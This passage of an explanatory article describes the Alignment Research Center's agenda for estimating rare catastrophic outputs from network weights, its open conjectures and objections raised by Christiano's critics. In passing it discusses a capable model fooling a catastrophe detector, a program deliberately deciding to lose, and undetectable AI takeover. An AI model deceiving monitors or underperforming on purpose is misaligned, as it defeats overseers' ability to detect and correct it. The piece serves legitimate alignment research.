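- ARC also used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another, and this worked, but no better than ordinary training.
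- The networks were untrained.

Training can make particular high-order correlations important, but the algorithm tracks mostly low-order ones. A layer of 256 neurons has about 33,000 pairs but about 175 million groups of four, so an explanation would have to indicate which groups matter. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a method for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights, and nobody has one. ARC has made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, a very wide hidden layer, and only the second layer trained.

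The Alignment Research Center also launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the platform AIcrowd, a public contest in which entrants try to improve on the center's algorithms for random MLPs.

### From an estimate to an aligned system

ARC's plan starts from a *catastrophe detector* C, which labels a model's output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). Developers could build one from several AI systems that investigate whatever the model does. They would then search for kinds of input on which the model M is most likely to cause a catastrophe, and train M to make

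E_x[C(M(x))],

the probability of catastrophe, as small as possible on them.

Sampling is impractical for estimating very small probabilities. Suppose C labels an output as catastrophic when three conditions all hold, each of which holds once in a million cases. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability is 10^(−18), and about three million samples are enough to estimate it. Without the explanation, sampling would need about 10^18 samples. Training a model to reduce this estimate would discourage catastrophic outputs even if it never produced one during training.

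The plan needs more than the two statements, and the other parts are less developed:

| What the plan needs | Where it stood in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Surprising behaviour always has an explanation | The no-coincidence conjecture, for circuits; nobody has proved or refuted it |
| An estimator that uses explanations and at least matches sampling | Achieved for wide random MLPs and some other random problems |
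| A way to find explanations during training | Partial progress on very simple networks |
| A way to handle real inputs, such as users' requests | ARC had spent little time on it |
| A function that scores outcomes as good or bad | ARC had spent little time on it |
| A way to tell when an outcome looks good for the wrong reason | No mathematical statement |

Real inputs are a problem because their distribution can't be deduced from a model's weights. No one can work out from the weights, for example, how often people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn this from samples because the world, unlike the model's weights, has not been optimized to look good to the people checking it. The estimator would treat the data as ordinary evidence and reason mechanistically only about the model.

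The last two rows of the table contain most of the original alignment problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the scoring function should defer to the user's future judgement on hard questions, and considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. A clever enough model could also fool the catastrophe detector, as the thief fools the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to prevent that, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher who wrote the article admits that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture and that he can't "even begin to articulate" how it would work. So ARC has precise statements about estimating a given quantity, but not about the question that led it to look for explanations.

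### Christiano's bets and the objections to them

Christiano, who had founded ARC and left, returned as its executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's agenda as the best single backup. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, which are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real data, and to use them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent.

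Christiano divides the agenda into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. Machine learning is the exception so far. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but they can't predict the figure by analysing its weights. The second, riskier bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less likely than not. He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a good chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

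David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. Part of the difficulty is deciding when a network's behaviour has been explained well enough. His post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* says that ARC had chosen two tasks to settle this, anomaly detection and estimating the probability of rare events. The explanation also has limited capacity, so there must be a way to choose which parts of the network's behaviour it should cover. Matolcsi calls this capacity allocation, and thinks it is crucial for explaining anything interesting and looks extremely hard.

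The Alignment Research Center (ARC) linked to Matolcsi's posts on its own site, in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, and recommended them to readers who want to understand the objections. The posts appeared before most of the work on the matching sampling principle. The principle answers part of his criticism by setting a standard for explanations, under which an explanation is good enough if it lets an estimator do as well as sampling. It doesn't solve capacity allocation, because one still has to choose which of the 175 million groups of neurons to track.

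One reader of *Returning to ARC* argued that alignment is a relation between a model, a person's intentions and their circumstances, so a complete account of the model's computation would not be enough to determine whether the model is aligned. For example, following an instruction literally can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another. Christiano replied that ARC is working first on phenomena with precise definitions, and that the hardest case is referring to things that have no good definition, such as the diamond's presence. He has ideas about this but says they are far from complete.

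Another reader called the agenda a bet on P = NP. Christiano answered that the two aren't really related. The no-coincidence conjecture would follow from P = NP, but it could also be true if P ≠ NP. The hope that training can find explanations concerns the networks developers build, not every possible circuit.

Asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like, Christiano said it would let people estimate the program's chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing out many games. It would not let anyone explain the rules of chess. Nor would it directly show that the program wasn't trying, but the estimated chance of winning would fall in positions where the program had decided to lose. He hopes that when a model began to attempt a takeover, the estimated chance of something looking "horribly wrong" to an investigator would similarly rise. He concedes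 that this would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover.

Christiano also acknowledged that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and said that explaining AlgZoo, a set of tiny models, would be a huge milestone. A reader responded that they had built a tool that derived the accuracy of several AlgZoo models, including one with 432 parameters, from the models' weights. The code was private, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

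### The four tests

The no-coincidence conjecture has fixed terms, meaning that two people could read it independently, choose the same distribution over circuits, and agree on what a verifier must do. The matching sampling principle also has fixed terms, except for "mechanistic". ARC's researchers say their opinions about that word are strong enough to guide their work, but an outsider who proposed an estimator would have to rely on the researchers to judge whether it was mechanistic.

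People could check a proof or refutation of the conjecture without taking a view on AI risk. However, a refutation would have to settle P versus NP, and a proof may not exist, so people may have to judge a candidate verifier by whether anyone can find a counterexample. Individual cases of the matching sampling principle are easier to test. ARC's claim about wide random networks comes with a theorem about running time and error, and a contestant with a better algorithm can show the improvement by measuring it.

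Both statements were revised because their first versions had trivial solutions. The current conjecture may still have some. Neyman notes that a verifier might satisfy it with strings that don't describe a circuit's structure in any natural sense, and he thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false.

The conjecture bears only indirectly on real systems, because it concerns random circuits and even a valid verifier would not help anyone find the explanations it accepts. It is mainly useful in practice as a test of ARC's assumptions. Neyman says that a refutation might lead ARC to give up the belief that neural networks can be explained and to change direction. The matching sampling principle is closer to practice, since developers could apply a good estimator to their own models. Neither statement covers what people intend, so whoever writes the catastrophe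 detector would have to supply that.
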